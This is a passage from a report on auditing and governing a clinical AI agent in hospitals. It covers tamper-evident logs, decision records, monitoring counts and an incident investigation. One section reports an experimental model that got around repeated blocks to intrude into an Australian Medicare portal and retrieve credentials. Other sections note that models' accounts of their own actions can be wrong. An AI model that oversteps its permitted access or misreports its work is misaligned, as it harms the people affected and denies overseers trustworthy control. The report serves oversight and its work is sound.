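Suppose someone later changes entry 1 to "next week". Its code becomes, say, 93B8, while entry 2 still contains A41C. Anyone who recalculates the codes will notice the mismatch. If the forger also puts the new code in entry 2, that entry's code changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3.

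A database administrator who controls the whole ledger can rewrite entry 1, recalculate every later code and produce a consistent chain with a false history. He can also delete entry 3, the last one, without breaking the chain, because entries 1 and 2 still match. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the chain alone cannot stop a privileged insider from deleting its most recent entries, or from replacing both the ledger and the software that checks it.

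They therefore require write-once storage, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and a sentinel that signs each entry. The hospital must also regularly publish the latest code to an outside witness. If it had sent D2E6 to an external auditor at 15:00, a chain that someone rewrote that evening would no longer contain that code. They see no need for a blockchain inside one hospital, since it would add cost without a stronger guarantee.

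The witness protects only entries made before the last publication. At 400 actions a day, daily publication leaves up to 400 actions unprotected, and hourly publication leaves about 17. The chain also does not show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. Nor can it reveal actions the agent never recorded, because the codes still match.

The chain also has to stay intact when records are lawfully deleted. In ClinGuard it consists of small envelopes, each with the codes and a pointer to the full decision record, which the system stores separately. The hospital could therefore delete a record at the end of its legal retention period without breaking the chain. In the tests, 100,000 envelopes took up 48 megabytes, and checking them all took less than a second. At one envelope per action, a year of the potassium agent's actions would need about 70 megabytes, though the full records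 would take more.

### One complete record

This is how the hospital could record the agent's first case, the high reading in August that came from a damaged sample. All names, numbers and versions are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Record 0811-217: repeat potassium test and telephone call for one outpatient |
| Trigger | Potassium of 5.8, filed on 11 August at 14:10, above the patient's cut-off of 5.5 |
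| Identity and authority | Agent's own account; unprompted, under version 4 of the permission, approved by the AI committee on 2 June |
| Software | Agent release 7.2; language model version of 14 July; instructions version 12 |
| Frozen input, 14:10 | Potassium 5.8 today and 4.6 on 20 April; kidney function slightly reduced on 20 April; spironolactone started on 21 July |
| Missing information | No laboratory comment on the sample; nothing on whether the patient takes potassium supplements |
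| Memory entries used | M-932, version 1, September 2025: patient does not open portal messages but answers the telephone; source, clinic receptionist |
| Proposal, 14:11 | Repeat test tomorrow morning; telephone script asking the patient to come in |
| Alternatives rejected | Portal message, because of M-932; repeat in a week, because of rule 7 |
| Rules applied | Rule 3, version 2, adult outpatient not on dialysis: passed. Rule 7, version 5, repeat by next morning if a drug that raises potassium is new: passed |
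| Verdict | Send to the duty doctor; the agent may not place this order |
| Approval | Dr Lena Hofer opened the draft at 14:22, changed "tomorrow morning" to "today" and signed at 14:26; her screen showed both potassium values, the new drug and M-932 |
| Execution | EHR placed the order at 14:26; a nurse telephoned the patient at 14:35 |
| Outcome | Repeat of 4.8 at 17:50; laboratory reported that the first sample was damaged |
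| Memory entry written | M-1107: damaged sample explains the 5.8 result only; source, laboratory; agent can read it until 9 November |
| Model's stated reason | "New spironolactone may have raised potassium"; text written by the model, not verified |
| Integrity | Code of this entry, code of the previous entry, signature |

The approval line includes Dr Hofer's edit because "approved" alone would not show that she found the proposal too slow. It also lists what her screen showed, which determines how much she could have checked. The system adds the execution and outcome as later entries and leaves the original proposal unchanged.

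If the agent later misapplied M-1107 to the sound reading of 6.1, the "memory entries used" line of that record would reveal it.

Most staff don't need all seventeen lines. Xu and colleagues, who designed the Clinical Harness, warn that an audit trail can be complete and still unusable. The duty doctor could see a two-line summary, while the patient safety officer could search by rule, model version or memory entry. If a hospital stored these fields as one block of text, staff would have to read 146,000 records a year to find every draft that used M-1107.

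### Putting the record into a standard format

Patients are often treated at several hospitals, and a record that only one vendor's software can read is of little use to hospitals without that software. Many health systems exchange data using the HL7 FHIR standard, which divides information into types called resources. Two of these resources cover most of the information needed for traceability.

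An AuditEvent describes something that happened in a system. It has fields for the kind of event, the time, whether it succeeded, who took part, which system reported it and which data it involved. A Provenance resource describes where a particular piece of data, such as an order, came from. It points to the data, names who or what produced it, on whose behalf and from which sources, and can include a digital signature. Both can name software as well as people, because FHIR can represent a program as a device.

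For the August order, an AuditEvent would show that the agent's account created the draft at 14:11. The Provenance resource would list the agent as author, Dr Hofer as the person who verified the order, and the 5.8 result as a source. If the hospital sends the order to an outside laboratory, it can include the Provenance resource.

Neither resource has dedicated fields for the agent's memory, the alternatives it rejected or what the doctor saw. The hospital could list M-932 as a source and attach the full decision record as a document. It also has to check which fields its vendor's software fills in, because a system can support FHIR but leave most optional fields empty. Wu and colleagues found that FHIR versions, extensions and populated fields differ from site to site, and that vendors tightly restrict write access to the EHR. Before signing the contract, the hospital should ask the vendor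 to export a test case and check whether the agent and the doctor appear separately.

### Why the agent's own reasons are unreliable

Asking the agent why it did something is no substitute for these records. A language model will nearly always produce a reason, but it generates that reason to fit the question and the draft, and the reason may not describe the calculation that led to the draft. In the 6.1 case, the old note may have caused the delay while the model writes that the patient "has been stable and has only mildly reduced kidney function". Both statements could be true and have had no effect on the date.

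Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning deserves somewhat more weight because it is available to the model when it produces the answer, but it can still omit the factor that decided the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that people can learn less about a model's behaviour from the reasoning it writes.

A model's account of its own actions can also be wrong, as happened with one operation in the WARD tests. In the design by Wu and colleagues, the agent's text does not count as evidence that a step is complete, so a referral is treated as sent only if the receiving system confirms it.

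The hospital should still store the model's stated reason if the doctor saw it, because it may have persuaded her to sign. The record should mark the text as the model's own, as the August record does.

### What the hospital can explain instead

The hospital can state with confidence which inputs the agent received and which rules applied. It can often also learn what difference an input made by rerunning the case with that input changed.

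Wu and colleagues used this method to test their sentinel. They froze 300 proposals, introduced five faults into each, and compared the sentinel's verdict on every altered version with its verdict on the original. For four kinds of fault, such as a reference to a policy that doesn't exist, the right check responded to the altered version and not to the original in at least 99% of cases. The comparison worked less well for the fifth, a missing prerequisite, because the originals already lacked a required form. Adding this fault still changed the verdict from "revise" to a block in more than 90% of cases. The researchers designed the faults around the sentinel's own checks, so these rates don't show how many naturally occurring errors it would catch.

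Because the sentinel follows fixed rules, one comparison shows what a change did. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the hospital has to run each version repeatedly. For the 6.1 case, staff might run the frozen input 20 times with the damaged-sample note and 20 times without it. If, for illustration, the agent proposes a week's delay in 17 runs with the note and 2 without it, the note very probably caused the delay. The hospital could explain this to the patient in one sentence, whatever reason the model gave.

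Replaying a case requires the original model version. If the vendor has retired it, the hospital can only test the new version, which may behave quite differently. A contract that lets the hospital keep an old version during testing should also let it rerun old cases on that version for some time afterwards.

Replaying a decision with one input removed can mislead when either of two inputs is enough to produce it. Suppose the agent would propose a week's delay because of either the damaged-sample note or an old comment that the patient's high readings are harmless. If staff remove only the note, the agent still proposes the delay, and they may wrongly conclude that the note had no influence. They also have to run a replay with both removed.

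### What US and European law require

HIPAA requires less detail than the August record contains. Its audit-controls standard (eCFR) requires hospitals and their vendors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient information, so a hospital that stores logs but never looks at them meets only half of the requirement. The standard lists no fields and doesn't mention model versions, memory or reasons. According to the US health department's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017), audit trails record activity by application processes as well as by users, and an agent's activity fits that description. A separate standard requires protection of patient information from improper alteration or destruction. Hash chaining can help meet it, though the rule doesn't name any technique.

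eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003) requires a hospital to keep its security policies for six years, along with records of any action, activity or assessment that HIPAA's Security Rule requires it to document. The six years run from the document's creation or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. People often cite this as the retention period for audit logs, but the section never mentions them, so whether it covers every raw log entry is open to argument. The potassium agent's retention schedule avoids this question by keeping logs and decision records at least as long as the medical record.

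The EU AI Act's logging duties are also fairly general, and like its oversight duties, they have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article's more specific list, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, applies only to certain biometric systems, so a vendor can't use it as a template for a clinical agent.

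Article 19 of the AI Act (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, summarises the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. The full wording, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, limits the deployer's duty to logs "under their control", and the provider's duty has the same limit. If the vendor holds all the logs, the hospital may have no duty to keep them and no evidence of its own. Six months is also far too short if a patient brings a claim over a delayed test two years later.

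Companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The potassium agent's hospital can check for both problems by asking its records staff to produce one complete record from seven months ago.

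The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on a high-risk system's output (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A good decision record can supply both without explaining the model's inner workings.

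Few patients will be able to use this right for medical devices, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that triage emergency patients. Medical devices generally fall under Annex I instead, so the right probably doesn't apply to the potassium agent's work with outpatients.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without meaningful human involvement. An outpatient whose doctor reviewed and signed the agent's draft may therefore have no specific right to an explanation under either law. He can still request a copy of his personal data under the GDPR, which would include much of the decision record. If he asks why his test came late, the hospital should show him the record and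 the result of any replay, even if no law requires it.

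## Auditing the records and investigating incidents

Decision records protect patients only if someone reads them, and nobody at the hospital can read 146,000 a year. If staff open them only after an accident, they will miss faults that don't cause an obvious accident. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that appears to run normally while becoming less reliable because its patients, data or surroundings have changed. After a model update, for example, the potassium agent might start proposing repeat tests in three days instead of one, and months could pass before a patient was harmed badly enough for anyone to file a report. The hospital therefore needs a few counts that staff check routinely, even when nobody has complained.

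### Six counts and who reads them

The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it stop or restrict the agent. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) similarly argue in *From principles to practice* that monitoring should specify what counts as unacceptable decline and what happens when someone detects it. They work at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, where doctors have used a generative AI tool on dialysis rounds since April 2024. They also want hospitals to specify which overrides and edits to keep for audit, though they don't claim that their own hospital has all these controls.

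The limits below are illustrative.

| What to count | Where the number comes from | Who reads it | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the permission | Software compares every action in the EHR's log with the permission | Security team, at once | One completed action stops the agent; repeated blocked attempts start an inquiry |
| Approvals given in seconds | Time between opening a draft and signing it | Patient safety officer, weekly | More than 5% in under five seconds: agent returns to silent running until the queue is shorter |
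| Overrides | Drafts that doctors reject, or whose plan they change | Clinical lead, weekly | Rate doubles or halves in a month: a specialist reviews 50 drafts blind |
| Unedited drafts | Drafts that doctors sign without changing a word | Patient safety officer, weekly | More than 95%: the officer plants errors, and one missed error returns the agent to silent running |
| Missed escalations | The laboratory's list of results of 6.5 or more, compared with the agent's pages | Clinical lead, every morning | One miss: staff take over the paging that day |
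| Missing records | Actions in the EHR's log that have no decision record | Records staff, daily | One such action that reached a patient: all automatic actions stop except emergency pages |

The last two counts depend on lists that the agent did not write. If a result never reaches the agent, the failure will show up in the laboratory's list but not in the agent's own records.

A blocked attempt to act outside the permission is less serious than a completed one because the control worked. It still needs an explanation, since an agent that tries to place orders forty times in a day may eventually find an unblocked route.

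Overrides are the hardest count to interpret. A rise may mean that the drafts have got worse, or that a new group of doctors distrusts them. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the expert panel often judged that clinicians had responded wrongly to the tool's advice, so an override does not show that the draft was bad. The table therefore lists a blind review as the response to a rise, rather than stopping the agent outright.

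### When an approval stops being a check

An approval prevents harm only if the doctor treats bad drafts differently from good ones. Suppose the agent drafts 100 orders a day and two are wrong. If the doctor signs all 100, both wrong orders go out, just as they would have without her. Her signature also gives nobody any new information, because a signed order still has a 2% chance of being wrong. If she stops one of the two wrong orders and signs the rest, the error rate among signed orders falls to about 1%.

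The approval rate alone can't show whether doctors are reading the agent's drafts, since a doctor who carefully reads 100 good drafts and one who signs them unread both approve all 100. The number of edits helps a little. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilots of AI-drafted replies, nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them. Researchers often measure these edits by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Orders for repeat tests are more standard than replies to worried patients, so more of the agent's draft orders should pass unchanged. But if doctors send 99% of the agent's messages to patients unedited, they have probably stopped reading them.

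Doctors may stop reading the drafts closely because earlier ones were good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

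| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The percentages don't carry over to the potassium agent, because the AI was simulated and almost a third of its later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. But in the experiment, ten good suggestions were enough to establish trust, and a duty doctor may have seen five hundred good drafts before the first dangerous one. She is also busier than a volunteer in a study. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tested AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that supervised drafting assumes reviewers will catch every critical error, although reviewers tend to perform worse under real workloads.

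The time a doctor takes to sign is a more direct measure. If a draft contains four test values, a drug list and a memory note, she needs perhaps 15 seconds to read it, so a signature after three seconds shows that she didn't. A long interval proves much less, because she may have opened the draft and then answered the telephone. The patient safety officer should look at these times by shift and queue length before looking at individual doctors, because sixty drafts at 15 seconds each take 15 minutes, and a doctor who doesn't have that long will sign faster.

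Reminding the doctor to read carefully won't help much if the queue stays the same length. The hospital can assign a second doctor to the queue or let the agent carry out the most harmless actions on its own. If it still can't staff a real review, it should either stop the agent from proposing these actions or openly move them to sampled review, with the evidence that stage requires. A signature given without reading is worse than either option, because the AI committee counts it as a safeguard and a court may count it as the doctor's decision.

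### How many actions to check by hand

Software can compare every action with the fixed limits in the permission, such as the patient's age or dialysis status. It is much worse at detecting that the agent misread a patient's consent or applied an exclusion to the wrong person. Someone has to read a sample of actions to find such breaches, and the size of the sample determines how long they go undetected.

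The calculation reverses the one for 250 clean reviews. Suppose 1 action in 200 breaks the permission in a way that only a person would notice. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such breach, the number of random checks, *n*, has to be:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

At 8 checks a day, 598 checks take 75 days. The agent takes 400 actions a day, about two of them breaches, so roughly 150 breaches will have occurred by then. If the person checking recognises only half the breaches she reads, she needs about 1,200 checks, which take 150 days.

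That may be acceptable for drafts that a doctor can still correct, but it is too slow for irreversible actions. Suppose 100 of the 400 daily actions are messages to patients and the breach rate is the same for every kind of action. A random daily sample of eight actions would include about two messages.

| Daily checks | Messages checked | Days for a 95% chance of seeing a breach in messages | Other actions checked | Days for the same chance in other actions |
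|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, at random | 2 | 299 | 6 | 100 |
| 8, mostly messages | 6 | 100 | 2 | 299 |
| 22, mostly messages | 20 | 30 | 2 | 299 |

Moving four checks from drafts to messages takes no extra work and finds the more harmful breaches about 200 days sooner. The third row takes more work, perhaps an extra hour a day, and about 15 bad messages will still go out within the 30 days. For rare and serious actions, such as a recorded call to a patient at night, the hospital should check every one the next morning.

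Software should pick the actions within each group at random, because people tend to choose records that are quick to read. It should pick them from the EHR and telephone system logs, so that the sample can include actions for which the agent left no decision record.

### Hyperscribe, a vendor's audit of its own agent

Few vendors have published what they found when they monitored a clinical agent in use. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts. It covers Hyperscribe, an agent made by the EHR company Canvas Medical. Like an ambient scribe, Hyperscribe listens to the consultation, but it then prepares structured changes to the chart, such as a new diagnosis or a prescription. It does this in four stages, in which it transcribes the audio, picks out instructions from the transcript,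 fills in the details of each instruction, and converts the result into a command the EHR can carry out. If audit logging is switched on, the system records the model's input and output at each stage, so staff can see where an error began.

Clinicians could comment on the agent during or after a visit. From September to December 2025, Canvas collected 107 comments.

| Theme (a comment could have more than one) | Comments |
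|---|---|
| Failed or incomplete chart commands | 42 |
| Positive observations | 26 |
| Problems with controls, such as pausing a recording | 22 |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 |
| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 8 |

In one of the eight speaker errors, the agent recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the fault to the second stage, where the instructions to the model were vague about who was speaking. The team rewrote the instructions and changed its speech-recognition supplier, and afterwards it received only two more comments about such errors.

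Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive observations rose from 14% to 45%. These are shares of the feedback, so they do not show how often the notes were wrong. Clinicians volunteered the comments, and the practices were early adopters, whose staff may have been unusually keen to help. The percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The share of error reports would also have fallen if the clinicians who met the most errors had stopped commenting.

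In the second part of the audit, twenty clinicians wrote rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a correct note should contain for one case. The study used 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. Of these cases, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and the rest were synthetic. A rubric counted only if it reliably scored the note its author thought best above the one its author thought worst. The team then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on every case, producing about 57,000 notes, and a language model scored them against the rubrics.

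| Version | Main change | Median score, % | A quarter of notes scored below, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 84.0 | 54.2 |
| 2 | New prompts and guardrails | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| 3 | Stricter data format | 83.6 | 50.0 |
| 4 | Instructions detected section by section | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| 5 | Newer underlying models | 94.7 | 81.0 |
| 6 | Cheaper models for simple stages | 94.8 | 81.0 |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3 | 80.0 |

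The score jumped when the underlying models changed. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than their own changes to prompts and data formats. The three versions that contained only Canvas's own changes scored no better than the baseline. The newer models came from outside suppliers, who could also release a model that does worse on these cases. For a hospital, the best use of such a benchmark may be to test each new model before accepting it.

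The rubrics and the comments also revealed different problems. The benchmark cases start from a finished transcript, so they can't reveal a faulty pause button or a microphone that confuses two voices. The comments revealed both, but they can't be used to compare versions on the same patients.

About 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had at least one error, such as output in the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these, and 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. If the potassium agent had the same completion rate, one or two of its 400 daily actions would never finish, so the hospital needs the daily count of missing records even when the software is reliable.

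The whole exercise took 919 hours of clinicians' time and about $25,000 of computing. The paper estimates that each clinician's rubric cost about $29.50, based on just under 18 minutes of work at $100 an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' time was worth about $92,000, more than three times the computing bill. Once the rubrics exist, testing another version costs about $3,600. A single small hospital would struggle to pay for the initial work, but several hospitals with the same vendor could share the cost.

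Canvas's staff led the study and the company paid for it. Four of the nine authors work for Canvas, and the other five were among the clinicians who wrote or checked rubrics. No outsider has repeated the work, and the study did not measure what happened to patients. Among the problems that need longer research, Shah and colleagues list data from one patient contaminating another's record, with the cause unclear. Such a case would barely show in a table of percentages, but it should lead a hospital to stop the agent the same day.

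### The Medicare portal, entered in June and reported in September

An incident in Australia, which did not involve a clinical deployment, shows how long a harmful action can go unnoticed. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands, opened internal files and wrote new ones. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the site holds totals and no patient histories.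 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails that the government released.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 55 |
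| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 89 |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. The evidence had existed since June, but nobody had looked at it. The agent had been blocked several times before it found a way around the blocks, so a daily count of blocked attempts, on either side, might have raised the alarm that week. The Australian prime minister said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

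After OpenAI knew, it took another 29 days to email the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). This first account was still incomplete. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, reproduced by IT-Online, said the model had retrieved some.

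OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer said the company would now notify those affected by an incident before it fully understood what had happened. He added that OpenAI had begun to monitor training in real time, which had let it report a later case in New South Wales within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

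A hospital also depends on its vendor to report incidents. Under HIPAA's breach rule (45 CFR 164.410), a vendor that exposes patient data must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovery. The contract for the potassium agent could require the vendor to phone a named person within, for example, 24 hours of suspecting an incident, and to send corrections later. The hospital should then call that number at night to check that someone answers.

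### Investigating one delayed test

In this invented example, the potassium agent has made its worst error. On Thursday 5 November, it applied the damaged-sample note to a valid reading of 6.1 and drafted an order for a repeat test the following week, which the duty doctor signed. On Monday 9 November, the patient arrives in the emergency department with weak legs and a potassium of 7.2.

The emergency team treats the patient and calls the duty doctor, who switches the agent off. New results now go to the doctors' inbox. Someone also has to list the tasks the agent left unfinished, because other patients may be waiting for messages it will no longer draft.

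Staff then have little time to preserve the records. The damaged-sample note expires from the agent's memory on 9 November, the day the patient comes in. Under the hospital's retention schedule, the session history from 5 November is deleted after seven days, on the 12th. The vendor's copy of the text lasts until early December. The patient safety officer suspends all three deletions, asks the vendor in writing to keep the model version, and copies everything to storage that the clinical lead and the vendor can't alter. Nobody should correct the note yet, because investigators need the memory exactly as it was on the 5th, and the note can't mislead anyone while the agent is off.

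Next the investigators reconstruct what happened. The decision record shows that the agent used the note, but the words "explains the 5.8 result only" are missing from the text the model received. Older records include them. The investigators find that the vendor's release of 20 October shortened every note before passing it to the model, and a replay of the case with the full note produces an order for the next morning. They also find that the doctor had sixty drafts waiting and signed this one after four seconds. They should record both causes, because repairing the software would not shorten the doctor's queue.

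Investigators should start searching for other patients as soon as they suspect the October release, without waiting for proof. The agent has taken about 8,000 actions since that release. Staff search the records of those actions for every draft that used a shortened note, whatever happened to the patient afterwards, and find 46 patients. Nine are still waiting for a repeat test, and a doctor telephones them that afternoon. A search limited to patients who came to harm would have missed all nine.

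Staff then correct the chart and the agent's memory. A nurse had copied the agent's phrase "known false high readings" into her visit note, so a clinician amends that note first. Staff restore the full text of the shortened notes from their sources and repeat the insert, change and delete test on an invented patient. The agent restarts only when the clinical lead and the chief medical information officer both agree.

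The chief medical officer should talk to the patient within about a day, before the investigation is finished. She can tell him that his repeat test should have happened sooner, that software proposed the date and a doctor approved it, and that the hospital is finding out why. Calling this "a computer error" would be misleading, because people chose the settings and signed the draft. Once the replay is complete, she should meet him again and show him the record. The nine patients who got a sudden telephone call should also hear why.

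Finally, the hospital reports the incident to its AI committee, its insurer and the vendor, which has to warn other hospitals that use the October release. If the agent counts as a medical device, the hospital has ten working days under US rules (21 CFR 803.30) to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must report a death to the FDA as well. HIPAA's breach rule doesn't apply here, because nobody disclosed the patient's data.

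### How ready hospitals are for an audit

The available figures suggest that many US hospitals could not carry out such an investigation quickly. *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (Black Book Research, 2025) reports a survey that asked 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025 how confident they were that they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days.

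| Hospitals | Leaders surveyed | Highly confident, % | Low confidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 facilities | 74 | 15 | 54 |
| 3–9 facilities | 71 | 21 | 43 |
| 10 or more, or academic | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| All | 182 | 22 | 44 |

The most common main obstacle, named by 41% of respondents, was too little documentation from vendors. Another 37% said they did not fully track data inputs and model versions. Without that tracking, nobody could have traced the delayed test to the October release.

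Black Book is a market research and advisory firm that mainly surveys buyers about healthcare technology vendors. It calls itself independent, but in the same announcement it urges hospitals to spend more on AI governance and promotes its own guide to the subject. It does not explain in the announcement how it chose the 182 leaders. The survey also measured leaders' confidence, which may be unfounded if they have never tried to produce such a record.

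A second survey reported worse results, but its evidence is weaker. Black Book Market Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (January 2026) reported that 76% of respondents had gaps in their audit trails and 84% did not capture overrides consistently. The announcement gives no sample size, and the firm's partner in the survey, Pedone AI Advisors, sells advice on these problems.

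Kevin Dunnahoo, who audits healthcare organisations for the consultancy Protiviti, told IT Brew that many boards now want a review of AI governance every year. Ryan Meehan, who leads the healthcare practice at the compliance firm Schellman, advises hospitals to keep documents ready that show how they decided to configure each agent. Both sell such work, but asking for this evidence is reasonable. A hospital can prepare by giving an employee from outside the project one patient's name and a date, and timing how long she takes to find out what the agent did that day and who allowed it.

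Such a drill covers only AI the hospital knows about. Dunnahoo regards unapproved tools as the biggest problem, because many monitoring products can't detect a doctor's own device if it uses her phone's connection. If she pastes a potassium result into a chatbot on that phone and follows its advice, the hospital's log will show that she opened the chart and ordered a test, but not that she used AI.

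## Weighing control against performance

Every control on the potassium agent requires money or a doctor's time. This is easy to justify while the doctor judges potassium results better than the agent does. If the agent became the better judge, requiring her signature might harm more patients than it protects. Physicians have publicly debated this possibility since August 2026, and a hospital has to take a position on it before deciding which approvals to keep.

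### Why accuracy does not confer authority

A surgeon with the best results in the country can't operate at another hospital without privileges there, the patient's consent and an institution that will take responsibility if the operation goes wrong. Her skill is a good reason to give her the authority to operate, but it doesn't replace that authority.

The same reasoning applies to a clinical AI agent, however accurate it becomes. A hospital can measure how often the potassium agent proposes the right date for a repeat test, but that measurement does not determine whether the agent may leave a message with the patient's daughter, or who pays if a test comes too late. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. Physicians pass examinations,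 but they also work under permissions that a hospital can withdraw.

Even a very accurate agent harms some patients. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the potassium agent makes 146 mistakes a year, and each of those patients needs someone who can find out what happened and put it right. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) argue from interviews that nobody can end up taking responsibility. Developers say they only built a tool, the organisations that deploy it point to the vendor's marketing, and clinicians carry the liability whether or not they follow the software's advice. A better model would make these disputes rarer but wouldn't settle who is responsible for the mistakes that remain.

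This argument shows that somebody must hold authority over the agent and answer for harm, but not that a doctor must sign every order. A hospital could accept responsibility in writing for the agent's orders, insure itself and let the agent place them. If a doctor's signature only puts a name on the order and prevents no harm, it doesn't benefit the patient.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

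The *JAMA* viewpoint "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" makes the opposing case. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler of the University of Pennsylvania wrote it with Neal Khosla and his father, Vinod Khosla. They say AI already matches or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from the patient, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They predict that AI working alone will probably be ready for some real clinical workflows by 2030, "maybe many".

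*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises evidence that bears on whether hospitals should have physicians review AI output. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing the two improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but where the AI alone did better, the pair did worse than the AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

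The viewpoint offers two explanations. People tend to override an algorithm even after being told that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to correct it, as studies of endoscopists suggest. If both are right, requiring a doctor to approve every output harms the patients whose correct treatment the doctor changes for the worse. In a reply published on Wachter's blog in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler add that American doctors already make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

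The table lists the main comparisons between AI and doctors in this debate. The viewpoint or the later reply cites all but the emergency study, which comes from Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*

| Task | AI | Doctors | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint (Google's AMIE) | 97% rated favourably | 50% | 159 simulated consultations with actors |
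| Naming the right diagnosis first (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of them | Complex real cases |
| Diagnosis within an $8,000 test budget (Microsoft) | About four times as often right | Worked without colleagues, books or the internet | 56 difficult cases |
| Diagnosis from emergency triage notes (OpenAI's o1-preview) | 67% | 55% and 50% | 76 real patients |
| Reaching the best insulin dose | Median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Randomised trial in type 2 diabetes |
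| Recommending treatment | Better recommendations | Worse, with access to the AI's | 461 real visits |

The two studies in the last rows are the most relevant to the potassium agent. Adjusting insulin, like following up a potassium result, is a narrow, repetitive task centred on a number. In the study of 461 visits, by Zeltzer and colleagues, the AI questioned real patients in an online chat before recommending treatment, so it worked from information that nobody had organised beforehand. But clinicians with access to the recommendations may not have read them, and the study compared the quality of recommendations, not patient outcomes. The gap between 67% and 55% in the emergency result is less decisive than it looks, because it amounts to only nine of 76 patients.

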